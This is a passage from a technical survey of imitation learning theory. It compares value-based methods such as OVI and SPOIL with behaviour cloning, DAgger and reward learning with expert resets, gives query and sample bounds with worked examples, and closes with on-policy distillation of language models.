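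The example compares the sizes of descriptions, not the difficulty of tasks. As Viano and colleagues point out, a policy that always takes action 0 does better than every expert in the family. Cloning would also do well here, because every policy in the smallest class that contains all the experts takes a safe first action. A learner could pick any of these policies without data and match the expert's return. If only one of the safe actions were best, Q^E would also have to encode the rule.

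When the expert is optimal, a value class never has to be larger than a policy class. Viano and colleagues show this by extending the one-step conversion of policies into rewards to tasks with several steps. The conversion again fails for experts who make random mistakes. Suppose only one of two actions is rewarded, and the expert picks it 90 per cent of the time. A learner that relies on the converted function picks it half the time and earns 0.4 points less per step than the expert, however many queries it makes.

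### OVI, one step at a time

The OVI algorithm (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation) starts from the performance difference lemma, which uses Q^E to compare the expert's actions with the learner's. The learner doesn't have access to Q^E, so it uses the candidate value function that makes its shortfall largest. If even that shortfall is small, the true shortfall is also small.

OVI learns a separate policy for each step h, in order from 1 to H:

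1. The learner runs n episodes up to step h, using the policies it has already fixed for the earlier steps.
2. The expert labels the state that each episode reaches at step h.
3. The learner starts with equal probabilities for all actions at this step.
4. The program finds the candidate value function Q under which the expert's labelled actions beat the learner's current policy by the widest margin.
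5. In every state, the learner multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This is a softmax update. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 K times.
6. The average of the K policies becomes the final policy for step h.

In the robot example, the learner initially takes the unsafe action a third of the time. The worst-case value function assigns ½ to each safe action and 0 to the unsafe one. With η = 1, each update multiplies the probabilities of both safe actions by 1.65 before rescaling. After ten updates, the probability of the unsafe action is 0.3 per cent, and over the first 100 policies it averages about 1 per cent. The value function doesn't depend on the string, so the policy also works for strings not seen in training. The learner never identifies which safe action the expert would have taken.

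The order of the steps matters because the learner's choices at step h don't affect which states it reaches at step h. The labels therefore stay useful through all K updates. If the learner changed its policy for all steps of the episode at once, each update would also change the states it had to learn about. Forward training uses the same order, and both methods must store a separate policy for each step.

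### The number of queries

If an episode is worth at most one point in total and the class has M candidate value functions, OVI needs on the order of

H⁵ log|A| log M / ε⁴

expert queries, where |A| is the number of actions. This omits constants and confidence terms. For 10 steps, three actions, 1,000 candidates and a tolerance of 0.1, it comes to 7.6 billion queries.

The fourth power comes from multiplying two factors of H²/ε². The first arises because the softmax updates need on the order of H² log|A|/ε² rounds to bring the regret below the tolerance. Each round adds another value function to the exponent of the policy, so K rounds can produce up to M^K different policies. The same labels have to give accurate comparisons for all of these policies, so the number of labels per step grows with K log M times the second factor of H²/ε².

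The bound improves to order 1/ε² if the class is convex, meaning that every average of candidates is also a candidate. The sum of k value functions is then k times a single candidate, so the number of possible policies no longer grows exponentially with K. Linear functions with bounded weights form a convex class, as do the functions with two adjustable numbers in the robot example, but a finite list of different functions does not.

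Viano and colleagues give two variants that need fewer queries for classes that are not convex. The third column applies to the same example.

| Algorithm | Expert queries | Queries in the example | Rollouts grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVI | H⁵ log\|A\| log M / ε⁴ | 7.6 billion | 1/ε⁴ |
| OVI+ | H³ log M / ε² | 690,000 | 1/ε⁴ |
| Q-OVI | H³ log M / ε² | 690,000 | 1/ε² |

OVI+ compares the average value of the expert's actions with that of the learner's own actions. Only the expert's average requires labels, and it doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so the labels have to give accurate estimates for M functions instead of M^K policies. OVI+ estimates the learner's average from new rollouts in each round.

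Q-OVI reverses the roles of the two players. It keeps a weight for every candidate value function and updates these weights gradually, while the policy responds with the best available actions. The method also reduces the number of rollouts and can produce a single policy for all steps. But it has to list the candidates one by one, which is impractical for neural networks. There is still no efficient algorithm with both rates of order 1/ε².

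These guarantees improve on cloning only if the policy class is much larger than the value class. For a deterministic expert, log-loss cloning needs log|Π|/ε demonstrations on this scale, each with H labels. So in the example, OVI+ needs fewer labels than cloning only if log|Π| is above about 6,900. The powers of H account for much of this difference, and Viano and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid them.

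OVI might also reduce computation for language models, though Viano and colleagues have not tested it on them. The method of Joshi and colleagues needs only a small reward class, but it has to search for the best complete answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible answers of 100 tokens. OVI instead adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, but its value class has to score unfinished answers, and the expert has to label text the learner wrote. Developers already use models that score partial solutions, and in on-policy distillation a teacher model assesses the student's own text.

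### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

A task with three places and two steps shows why an offline learner can't use a value class in the same way. A kart starts at a fork. The left road leads to a meadow, where steering in either direction earns a point. The right road leads to a bridge, where only steering left earns a point in one version of the task, and only steering right does in the other. The expert always drives to the meadow.

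The expert would steer correctly on the bridge if it ever went there, so Q^E gives both roads a value of 1. Two candidate value functions cover both versions of the task, and they differ only on the bridge. No demonstration includes the bridge, so even unlimited demonstrations can't determine which candidate is correct.

Many algorithms produce value-induced policies, which compute the probability of an action from a weighted sum of candidate value functions, for example with a softmax. Such a policy has to give equal probability to actions with equal values. It therefore takes the road to the bridge half the time and, on average over the two versions, steers the wrong way there half the time. Its average gap is ¼, however much data it has. Viano and colleagues prove that no offline learner with value-induced policies can guarantee a smaller gap on a three-state task with two candidate value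 functions. OVI's policies are also value-induced, but its rollouts reach the bridge, where the expert can label the correct direction.

Cloning avoids this failure by copying the turn to the meadow from a single demonstration. But every offline learner fails on a larger road network. Suppose there are X rare forks, and an episode starts at each with probability q = 8ε/X. The other episodes start at a common fork whose layout is known. At each rare fork, one road leads to the meadow and the other to the bridge, but which is which differs between tasks. The expert again always drives to the meadow. Both roads have a value of 1 at every fork, so two candidate value functions still cover all the tasks.

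At a fork that is missing from the demonstrations, the learner chooses the bridge half the time and then loses the point half the time. With n demonstrations, the average gap over all the possible tasks is therefore at least

X × q × ¼ × (1 − q)ⁿ = 2ε(1 − q)ⁿ,

which is above ε if n is below X/(16ε). With 1,000 rare forks and a tolerance of 0.01, the learner needs about 8,700 demonstrations. This reproduces the order X/ε in the main lower bound of Viano and colleagues, which holds for every offline learner even though the class has only two value functions and the task only two steps.

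A learner that can query the expert needs only one label from the bridge, and after that it doesn't matter which road it takes at any fork. DAgger would also succeed after one such label in this version, so the example shows the advantage of queries but not an advantage of OVI over DAgger. Viano and colleagues compared the two algorithms in an extended version of their own construction, and OVI's return gap shrank much faster. DAgger's trajectories became more like the expert's, while OVI matched the expert's return with trajectories that stayed as different from the expert's as at the start.

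### Adding rollouts to the demonstrations

The theorem applies only to learners with neither rollouts nor expert queries, so it doesn't settle what reward learning can do. Viano and colleagues say they are the first to study this value assumption on its own. The earlier methods they survey that combine demonstrations with rollouts all rely on other assumptions.

The network of forks gives a partial answer. One demonstration shows that the expert ends up in the meadow, and rollouts show where the roads lead, so a learner with both can reach the meadow from every fork it has visited. But because rewards are hidden, rollouts don't show how to steer on the bridge. At a fork that appears in neither its demonstrations nor its rollouts, the learner loses ¼ of a point on average. It therefore needs about 8,700 episodes in total, of which only one has to be a demonstration. If it knew the dynamics,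 one demonstration would be enough without any rollouts.

The next table shows which assumptions allow a general guarantee when the dynamics are unknown and the task has several steps. "Yes" means the total number of episodes can be polynomial in H, 1/ε and the logarithm of the size of the class. OVI's guarantee also depends on log|A|. The top and bottom rows summarise the results of Viano and colleagues, and the middle row follows from the road networks in this section and in the section on reward classes.

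| Data | Class contains the reward | Class contains Q^E | Class contains the expert's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | No | No | Yes (cloning) |
| Demonstrations and rollouts | No | No | Yes (cloning) |
| Expert queries | No | Yes (OVI) | Yes (DAgger) |

It is still unknown whether a few demonstrations are always enough under the value assumption when rollouts are plentiful, so a "No" in the middle row doesn't mean that the learner needs many demonstrations.

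### Richer classes and wider demonstrations

An offline guarantee is possible under the stronger assumption that the value class contains the action-value function of every policy, not just the expert's (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025, *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*). Moulin, Neu and Viano argue that this assumption can be more plausible than a small policy class when people provide the demonstrations, because people act inconsistently and respond to things the recordings don't show.

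The algorithm SPOIL (Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning) uses the form of the performance difference lemma that involves the learner's action-values instead of the expert's. Like OVI, it alternates between choosing a worst-case value function and making a softmax update, but it makes all its comparisons on recorded states.

The three-place task shows what the stronger assumption adds. If the learner steers at random on the bridge, the road to the bridge has a value of only ½. A class that satisfies the assumption must contain a function that assigns this value. That function gives the expert's choice, the road to the meadow, a value of 1, and picking a road at random an average value of only ¾. SPOIL would select this function and shift the learner towards the meadow.

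Viano and colleagues tested SPOIL and OVI on the task from their proof, where the class had only two functions and the assumption failed. Over 500 runs, SPOIL's average gap stayed constant and OVI's fell to zero. Adding functions to a class does not reliably make the assumption hold, because the learner can then produce new policies, whose value functions must also be in the class.

If all the value functions are linear in d known features, SPOIL needs on the order of d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) demonstrations, where γ is the discount factor and ε is the tolerance. For d = 10, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 10 points, this formula gives 10 million. The corresponding formula for Syed and Schapire's MWAL algorithm gives 230, but MWAL requires known dynamics. For general value classes, SPOIL's bound grows with 1/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴).

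Demonstrations that cover more states can replace this assumption. Viano and colleagues prove that SPOIL works with only Q^E in the class if the expert is optimal and visits often enough every state that the learner might visit. A coefficient C measures how much more often the learner could visit a state than the expert does. The bound on the number of demonstrations grows with C⁴, so C = 10 can multiply it by 10,000. For convex classes, it grows with C². In the three-place task, C is infinite because the expert never visits the bridge. Viano and colleagues do not expect the condition on the expert's visits to be easy to satisfy in practice.

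They also analyse a version of OVI that trains on both the expert's states and the learner's, all labelled by the expert. It works if the class contains either Q^E or the value functions of all the policies the learner generates, and the engineer doesn't have to know which of the two it contains.

### IQ-Learn and the flow of value

A value function can also replace the reward in reward learning. *IQ-Learn* (2021) introduced a method that uses one function, Q, to represent both the policy and the reward, so it doesn't need a game between a reward player and a policy player. The policy is the softmax of Q. The implied reward for an action is Q(s, a) minus the expected V of the next state, where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions.

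The method looks for a Q under which the demonstrations earn a high implied reward relative to the value of the starting state. For a single demonstration without discounting, with V equal to zero after the last step, this comparison is

Σₕ [Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁)] − V(s₁) = Σₕ [Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ)] = Σₕ log π(aₕ | sₕ).

The right-hand side is the log-probability of the expert's actions, which log-loss cloning maximises. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives this equivalence for the main part of the objective and adds that this part doesn't identify a unique reward. Raising Q by the same amount for every action in a state can change the implied rewards without changing the policy. *Dual RL* (2023) found a similar equivalence for one offline variant, which reduces to implicit behaviour cloning.

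Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning Provably Free of Compounding Errors* that IQ-Learn reduces to cloning even when it also trains on rollouts, and that its return gap can grow with H². Many researchers had believed that the rollouts made it better than cloning. But in states missing from the demonstrations, IQ-Learn lowers the values of all actions equally, so nothing makes the learner prefer the action that leads back to states in the demonstrations.

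*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning Provably Free of Compounding Errors* proposes an alternative, Dual Q-DM, which adds Bellman constraints. These tie the value of an action to the values of the states it leads to. Suppose a kart is beside the track, where the expert never drove, and one steering action leads back to the racing line. The racing line has a high value because the expert drove there in the demonstrations, and the constraint passes some of this value on to the action. The paper calls this process value flow. It proves that Dual Q-DM is equivalent to adversarial imitation and can recover the expert's actions in unvisited states.

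Dual Q-DM thus gets the benefit of reward matching without adversarial training. The offline lower bound still applies, because the method can propagate value to the right action only if the learner knows or can find out where actions lead. Viano and colleagues suggest a related use of the Bellman equation in OVI. If each step earns at most one point, the program could discard candidates whose values change by more than that from one step to the next. This would shrink the class without removing Q^E.

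### Small networks in four control tasks

Viano and colleagues tested whether a value function is easier to represent in practice. They used four standard tasks from the Gymnasium library: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum). Each expert was a network with two layers of 64 units. The learners also had two layers, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units each. Cloning and SPOIL received ten demonstrations, while DAgger and OVI received labels on ten of the learner's own episodes. Each method ran with 50 random seeds.

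With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI did well even with two units per layer. SPOIL usually declined faster than OVI, especially on CartPole and Acrobot. This fits the theory, since a small network is less likely to represent the value functions of all the learner's policies than the expert's alone.

On CartPole and Acrobot, the two value-based methods clearly beat cloning and DAgger. On Pendulum and LunarLander, the two methods with expert queries did best, so training on states the learner visited seems to have mattered more there than the choice between value functions and policies.

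The version of OVI in these tests differed from the algorithm in the theorem. It used one network for all steps, updated the whole policy after each labelled episode and only approximated the softmax update. It also trained on a mixture of expert and learner episodes because this improved its results, so some of its lead may come from the mixture. The researchers tuned every method for the full-size network and kept the same settings for the smaller ones, which may have disadvantaged some methods. Network width is only a rough measure of what a learner can represent.

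The comparison didn't include a method that learns a reward function and uses rollouts. Such a method might also have worked well with small networks, since it can train in the environment and doesn't have to reproduce every expert action.

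## The cost of optimising the learned reward

Reward learning requires rollouts in the environment as well as demonstrations. In each round of the reward game, the policy player must find a policy that scores well on the current reward, which is a complete reinforcement learning problem. Most bounds on the number of demonstrations assume this problem is solved. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that solving it can require a number of rollouts exponential in H.

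### A tree with billions of paths

The tree mentioned earlier has three actions at each of 20 steps and about 3.5 billion complete paths, each ending at its own leaf. The expert always takes the leftmost branch, and only the leaf it reaches earns a point. The reward class has one candidate reward function for each leaf.

The reward player picks the candidate that gives a reward only at the expert's leaf. The learner starts every rollout at the root and gets no reward until it happens to reach that leaf, and failed rollouts don't indicate which path to try next. If it tries the paths in random order, it needs 1.7 billion rollouts on average. Adding one more step to the tree triples this number. Swamy et al. prove a lower bound of order |A|^H for the standard versions of the game.

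One demonstration provides enough expert data here, since it shows the whole path and cloning would copy it without any rollouts. The exponential cost arises because the standard algorithms use the demonstrations to choose a reward but not to search for a policy. This result is consistent with the polynomial rollout counts for tabular problems and structured dynamics. Those counts either grow with the number of states, which exceeds five billion in this tree, or assume a structure that the tree need not have.

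The learner may have to repeat the search each time the reward changes. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a small tree in which the expert's path is not optimal under any candidate reward, because some other leaf always has a higher reward. Whenever the learner finds that leaf, the reward player moves the extra reward to a neighbouring one. The learner then has to search the tree again, even though the optimal policy it is looking for is not the expert's.

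### Competing only with the expert

Ren and his co-authors prove that the learner only has to do about as well as the expert, on average over the rounds, rather than find the best policy for each reward. Suppose the learner averages 3 points less per lap than the expert on the rewards it receives, and the reward player could have widened that average gap by 2 points by choosing the best single reward in hindsight. Because the true reward is one of the candidates, a random mixture of the learner's policies is at most 5 points per lap behind the expert on it.

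This allows the policy player to confine its search to states near the expert's. PSDP (Policy Search by Dynamic Programming), a 2003 algorithm by Bagnell and co-authors, does so with resets. For a given reward, it works backwards through the lap:

1. The program resets the learner to states that the expert visited at the last step, and chooses the rule that earns the most there.
2. It moves back one step and resets the learner to the expert's states at that step. The learner tries an action, and the rules already chosen finish the lap.
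3. The program chooses the rule with the highest totals, then repeats step 2 until it reaches the start.

On the tree, 60 short rollouts are enough, three for each step.

Swamy and colleagues built two reward-learning algorithms on this idea. MMDP produces a separate rule for each step, and NRMM produces one policy for the whole lap. For each of its H steps, MMDP needs on the order of

H³ |A|² log(|Π||R|/δ) / ε²

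environment steps, where ε is the error that remains after training, per step of the lap. Its return gap is then at most εH². For H = 100, three actions, a logarithm of 10 and a gap of 10 points, ε has to be 0.001, and the total is about 9 × 10¹⁵ environment steps, ignoring constants. That is far below the 5 × 10⁴⁷ paths in a tree of this depth, but no project could run that many. For a fixed return gap, the bound grows with the eighth power of H. It is polynomial, which is a statement about growth and not about practical cost.

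### What the resets give up

Ordinary reward matching has a gap of at most εH, so expert resets add a factor of H. The fork from the earlier sections shows why. If resets spread training evenly over a 100-step lap, only one state in a hundred is at the fork, so a wrong turn there adds as little to the average error as it does in cloning. If every rollout starts at the beginning of the lap, the learner always meets the fork, and the same policy's error is a hundred times larger. Swamy and colleagues use an equivalent task to show that the quadratic bound for their algorithms is tight.

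Cloning has the same worst-case bound without any rollouts, but resets can still help because they let the learner observe what its later rules do. Suppose a kart earns a point per step in the upper two of three lanes, and the expert stays in the middle lane. The learner's rule for the second step moves the kart down one lane on one lap in ten, and all later rules go straight. If the learner clones the expert's first step, the kart stays in the middle lane at that step and loses an average of 9.9 points over 100 steps. With MMDP, the learner would move up at the first step, so a later slip would end in the middle lane and lose no points.

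A third algorithm, FILTER, starts some rollouts from expert states and the rest normally. Its gap is at most the smaller of the two bounds, each of which depends on a different error. The researchers could not prove how quickly training on the mixture reduces either error, so FILTER is not guaranteed to achieve both polynomial search and linear growth.

The FILTER experiments covered simulated walking robots and mazes. In the walking tasks, every method had 25 demonstrations, and random actions sometimes replaced the learner's choices. In four of five environments, FILTER found good policies with fewer interactions than the same method without resets. Resetting half of the rollouts worked best for walking robots, while resetting all of them worked best in mazes. This fits the theory, since exploration is harder in a maze. But a physical robot can't easily start in the middle of a stride,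 so the method largely depends on a simulator.

### Mixing expert and learner data

Ren and colleagues wanted the benefit of resets without having to reset the real environment. Their first method, HyPE, adds the expert's recorded transitions to the learner's data when fitting an action-value function for the current reward. On the tree, a single demonstration contains the rewarded leaf and the 20 actions that lead there. HyPE can pass the leaf's value back along this path before the learner has reached the leaf.

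With M updates per reward, HyPE's policy search leaves a gap of order H²/√M relative to the expert. Ren and colleagues say that order H² updates avoid compounding errors. For H = 100, that is 10,000 updates, which gives a bound of order 100 points, the value of a whole lap. Reducing the bound to 10 points takes about a million updates. The guarantee also requires that one step of planning turns any candidate value function into another candidate, and that the environment has a low-dimensional structure.

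The second method, HyPER, fits a model of the dynamics to expert and learner data and resets the learner to expert states inside that model. It needs real rollouts only to collect data for the model. An average model error of ε_M can increase the gap by as much as 2√ε_M H² points, so keeping this term to 10 points when H = 100 requires ε_M to be at most 0.00000025. As with MMDP, the worst-case guarantee has much stricter requirements than the experiments did.

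On four simulated walking robots with 64 demonstrations, both methods approached the expert's return with fewer interactions than FILTER, IQ-Learn and ordinary reward matching. Their lead was largest on the hardest tasks. HyPER ran for 150,000 environment steps and the other methods for a million.

The results were more mixed in two large mazes, where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal. FILTER and the other interactive baselines earned no reward. HyPE earned some, but did worse than cloning unless it also used real resets. Without resets, HyPER did better than cloning and reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. Ren and his co-authors add that the strongest maze results in the 2023 work had also used mixed data, so resets alone do not explain them. All methods had a public dataset of about a million transitions, which HyPER also used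 to pretrain its model. The experiment therefore shows that HyPER needs fewer rollouts when expert data is plentiful, but it does not test the case where expert data is scarce.

### When the class doesn't contain the expert

The guarantees for these methods assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert. Without that assumption, polynomial search can be impossible. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues base this conclusion on a theorem in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia et al., 2023). For any H and any number C up to 2^H, there is a class of C policies and a family of two-action tasks for which every algorithm needs on the order of C queries, to an expert or a simulator, to get within ¼ of the best policy in the class.

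The learner in this theorem has better access than any method in this section. It sees the true reward, its simulator can start from any state, and its expert reveals the value of any action. The learner can work out the expert's preferred action from these values, so action labels contain less information and the result also applies to DAgger's queries. For H = 20 and C = 2²⁰, log|Π| is only 14, but the learner needs on the order of a million queries.

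Espinosa-Dice and his co-authors call this a limit on computational efficiency, by which they mean the number of interactions. It isn't a limit on processing time, and it doesn't mean that the learner needs many demonstrations. They show this with a second algorithm, STILE, which knows the dynamics. For every pair of policies, STILE finds the function of states and actions that best separates them. It then chooses the policy whose averages on all these functions are closest to those in the demonstrations. Its gap is at most of order

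H × (distance from the expert to the nearest policy in the class) + H √(log|Π| / N),

where N is the number of recorded state-action pairs and the distance is between state-action distributions. With 2²⁰ policies, about 1,400 pairs reduce the second term to a tenth of H, ignoring constants and confidence terms. But the program has to compare 550 billion pairs of policies. STILE therefore needs little expert data and no queries, but it has to know the dynamics and do an impractical amount of computation.

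### Reward-agnostic policy completeness

The lower bound leaves room for efficient methods on tasks with more structure. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose a condition that measures how much the learner loses by having to choose from its class. The advantage A(s, a) of an action is the reward gained by taking it once, compared with following the current policy π throughout. For a given π and reward r, the completeness error is

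average of maxₐ A(s, a) − max over π′ in Π of the average of A(s, π′(s)),

with s drawn from the expert's states. The first term is the improvement available if the learner could pick any action in each state. The second is the best improvement that a policy in the class can achieve. The reward-agnostic error, ε_Π, is the largest difference for any policy in Π and any reward in R.

Suppose the kart's camera can't distinguish two kinds of bend, and each kind makes up 5 per cent of the expert's states. Braking is better by 0.4 points at the first kind, and accelerating is better by 0.4 points at the second. The current policy brakes at both. A policy that could distinguish them would accelerate only at the second kind, improving the average by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 points. The learner has to treat both kinds alike, so an equal loss at the first kind would cancel any gain from accelerating at the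 second. The completeness error for this policy and reward is therefore 0.02. If the same action were best at both kinds of bend, the error would be zero, even if the expert drove in a way the learner couldn't copy.

The condition is also demanding because it must hold for every policy and reward that training might produce, including rewards the expert never pursued. A class can therefore contain the expert and still have a large ε_Π.

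### GUITAR and its bound

GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets) repeats two steps. A no-regret algorithm updates the reward so that the expert scores well and the learner badly, and PSDP then computes a new policy for that reward. The resets can use the expert's states or a mixture of these with states from other recordings. With unlimited expert data and resets to expert states, the average gap over n rounds is at most

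H ε_Π + H²ε + H √(log|R| / n),

where ε is the remaining error of PSDP. More search reduces the second term and more rounds reduce the third, but nothing reduces the first for a fixed class. In the example of the bends, if no other policy or reward gives a larger error, the first term is 100 × 0.02 = 2 points. This equals the actual loss of a kart that always brakes but otherwise drives like the expert, since it meets five bends of the second kind per lap.

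The paper describes the bound as linear in H if ε_Π stays constant as H grows and ε is at most 1/H. However, each step earns at most one point, so no policy can be more than H points behind, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is well below one point and ε is well below 1/H. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues), an earlier version of the work, notes that ε_Π can be as large as H, in which case the first term is H² and the bound guarantees nothing.

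With N recorded state-action pairs, the bound gains a term of order H√(log(|R|/δ)/N). For 1,000 candidate rewards and 95 per cent confidence, about 99,000 pairs, or 990 laps of 100 steps, reduce this term to one point if the pairs are independent. The size of the policy class increases the misspecification term only slightly, from 2 points to 2.2 for the class of tables with log|Π| of 1,099. This result understates how many rollouts GUITAR needs, because the theorem for limited data assumes that PSDP makes no errors. Without that assumption, a richer policy class would require more rollouts, as it does for MMDP.

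Resets alone cannot replace the completeness condition. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can efficiently find the best policy in an arbitrary class, even with resets to a distribution that covers every state the policies in the class are likely to visit. PSDP can fail even if the class contains the optimal policy. Whether another algorithm could succeed in that case is still open.

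### Where to start the rollouts

If the learner can't reach some of the expert's states, practising there wastes rollouts. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore suggest resetting the learner to states visited by the best policy it can follow. They tested this on a four-legged robot in a small maze. In one version, a barrier blocked the expert's route, so the learner had to take another corridor. In the other, episodes ended after 50 steps, before the learner could reach the second half of the maze.

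GUITAR, FILTER and ordinary reward matching differed only in where their rollouts started. With the barrier, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. With the time limit, it learned faster than FILTER. It also learned faster than ordinary reward matching on two simulated robots that had different limbs and joints from the expert and could not be reset to the expert's states.

These tests gave GUITAR considerable help. In the test with the time limit, its reset states came from the expert's runs, cut off at the limit. In the other tests, they came from 100,000 recorded pairs from a policy already trained to do the task under the learner's constraints. One cloning baseline combined these extra recordings with the expert's, but none used them alone, so the experiments don't show whether copying them would have been enough. In the test with the barrier, the learned reward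 depended only on the robot's position along one axis, so it could not penalise the different route. This was a reasonable choice, but it required knowing which part of the expert's behaviour didn't matter.

The theory also predicts a smaller benefit from extra recordings than the experiments show. Let C_B be the largest factor by which the expert visits a state more often than the policy that produced the extra recordings. When log(|Π||R|/δ) is 20, unlimited extra data improves the bound only if C_B is below about 1.6 with 50 expert pairs, or below 1.06 with 5,000. The maze tests used 100,000 expert pairs, which makes the threshold lower still. The extra recordings largely avoided the expert's route in the test with the barrier and covered only the first part of it in the test with the time limit, so C_B was far above these values in both. The gain in the mazes probably came from easier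 exploration, which the bound for limited data leaves out.

Resets can also be approximated by running a cloned policy for a random number of steps before the learner takes over. In further tests with less than one full episode of expert data, this helped when the cloned policy was good but brought no visible benefit on the humanoid robot, where cloning did badly.

### The bill for DAgger

DAgger does not search for a rewarding path. In the tree, one expert rollout provides 20 labels, and fitting them solves the task. In general, each round requires collecting some rollouts, getting the expert's labels and solving one supervised learning problem. For H = 100 and μ = 2, the analysis by Ross and colleagues requires on the order of 200 rounds to reduce the regret term to a constant if each round has enough rollouts, or 40,000 if each has only a few.

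With 1,000 candidate rewards, GUITAR needs about 69,000 rounds to reduce its reward term to one point, and PSDP solves 100 learning problems in each round. The total is 6.9 million problems, compared with 200 or 40,000 for DAgger. Each of GUITAR's problems also requires rollouts from reset states to the end of the lap to estimate the value of the available actions. These counts are upper bounds with constants omitted, and both methods assume that a program can solve each learning problem.

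DAgger can run quickly despite the lower bound for misspecified classes, because it is only guaranteed to do about as well as its class can fit the expert's labels. When that fit is poor, the resulting policy can be bad. GUITAR can do better if different actions earn nearly the same reward, because it doesn't have to predict the expert's choice. It needs more computation than DAgger, but no expert queries after the demonstrations. The experiments with FILTER, HyPE, HyPER and GUITAR didn't include DAgger, so there is no direct measurement of how many rollouts one expert label saves.

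## Learners that cannot copy the expert, and experts that make mistakes

Expert labels are easy to get when the expert is a program. A large language model can score every token that a smaller one writes, and developers often find that training on these scores works better than copying the large model's answers. Under two conditions, the log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues seems to leave little room for this advantage, since a language model uses the same policy for every token. The first is that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, which may be false for a small model with a large teacher. The second is that the recorded expert is the one the learner should match, which is false if its recordings contain random mistakes.

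### On-policy distillation

In the usual form of distillation, a teacher model writes answers and the learner trains on them with log loss. This is behaviour cloning, and developers call it supervised fine-tuning. It is still the dominant practice, according to Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. On-policy distillation reverses the roles. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which credits DAgger as an inspiration, describes a simple version:

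1. The learner writes an answer.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token, given the text before it.
3. Each token earns a reward of log(teacher's probability / learner's probability).
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with a high reward more likely. It judges each token separately, without regard to later ones.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens, one right and one wrong. The learner gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives the right one 0.99. The reward is 0.68 for the right token and −3.9 for the wrong one, or −1.6 on average. The negative of this average is the reverse KL divergence, which falls to zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

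The forward KL divergence averages over the teacher's choices instead. To minimise it, the learner trains to predict the token the teacher would have written next in the learner's own text, which is DAgger with log loss. When the learner can't match the teacher, the forward divergence mainly penalises it for missing something the teacher might write, while the reverse divergence mainly penalises it for writing something the teacher would not.

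*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested both divergences. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the learners, which had already been fine-tuned, had 77 to 800 million. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic, on-policy distillation improved the learners by about twice as much as the usual methods. Which divergence worked better depended on the task. In one comparison, on-policy training with 5 per cent of a set of news articles worked better than distillation from fixed summaries of the whole set.

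Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained on answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60 per cent on competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70 per cent with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that further fine-tuning would have taken 9 times as much computation to reach the same score, or 30 times as much if the teacher first had to write the answers. It based these estimates on extrapolating a trend to 2 million prompts and did not run that fine-tuning.

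### How errors grow when the class is too small

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study learners whose policy class doesn't contain the expert. They measure a policy's error as the squared Hellinger distance between its answers and the expert's. They prove that, for any objective that scores one token at a time, the learner's error can exceed that of the closest policy in the class by a factor of order H, where H is the number of tokens in an answer. If the closest policy's error is 0.0001 and answers have 1,000 tokens, the learner's error can be about 0.1, ignoring constants.

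Counting wrong tokens shows how such a factor can arise. Suppose two policies each write 1,000 answers of 100 tokens. One gets every token wrong in a single answer, and the other gets one token wrong in each of 100 answers. Both make 100 errors, but the first has errors in 0.1 per cent of its answers and the second in 10 per cent.

Log loss also rules out any policy that gives zero probability to a single recorded token, even if the policy matches the expert on everything else. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore modify the loss, which reduces the error amplification factor to order H, up to logarithms. For linear models of text, their version runs in polynomial time. Another offline method, which doesn't score tokens one by one, keeps the factor constant, but they find that lowering error amplification takes more computation.

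Expert queries don't remove the factor of H, because the lower bound also covers next-token objectives that train on the learner's own text. So this theory explains why fine-tuning a small model can go wrong, but not why on-policy distillation does better. In *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), Li and Zhang studied DAgger-style learning with misspecified classes. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Li and Zhang's guarantees also depend on the horizon and need strong assumptions about the task.

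### A barrier with a single step

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that distance from the expert is the wrong measure for a small learner. They compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large reasoning model, with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The models' distributions of answer length alone differed by 30 per cent in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Yet their accuracy on competition problems differed by only 5.5 points. A small learner may need to reason for longer than its teacher and still reach the same result.

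They therefore study how much reward the learner earns, and treat a whole answer as one action, so that H is 1 and errors can't compound. Even then, demonstrations can be a poor source of data. Suppose an exam has 1,000 equally likely questions. For each one, the teacher gives an elegant answer 99 per cent of the time and a plain one otherwise, and both are correct. The learner can't produce the elegant answer. It can give either of two plain answers, but only one is correct, and it can't tell which without help.

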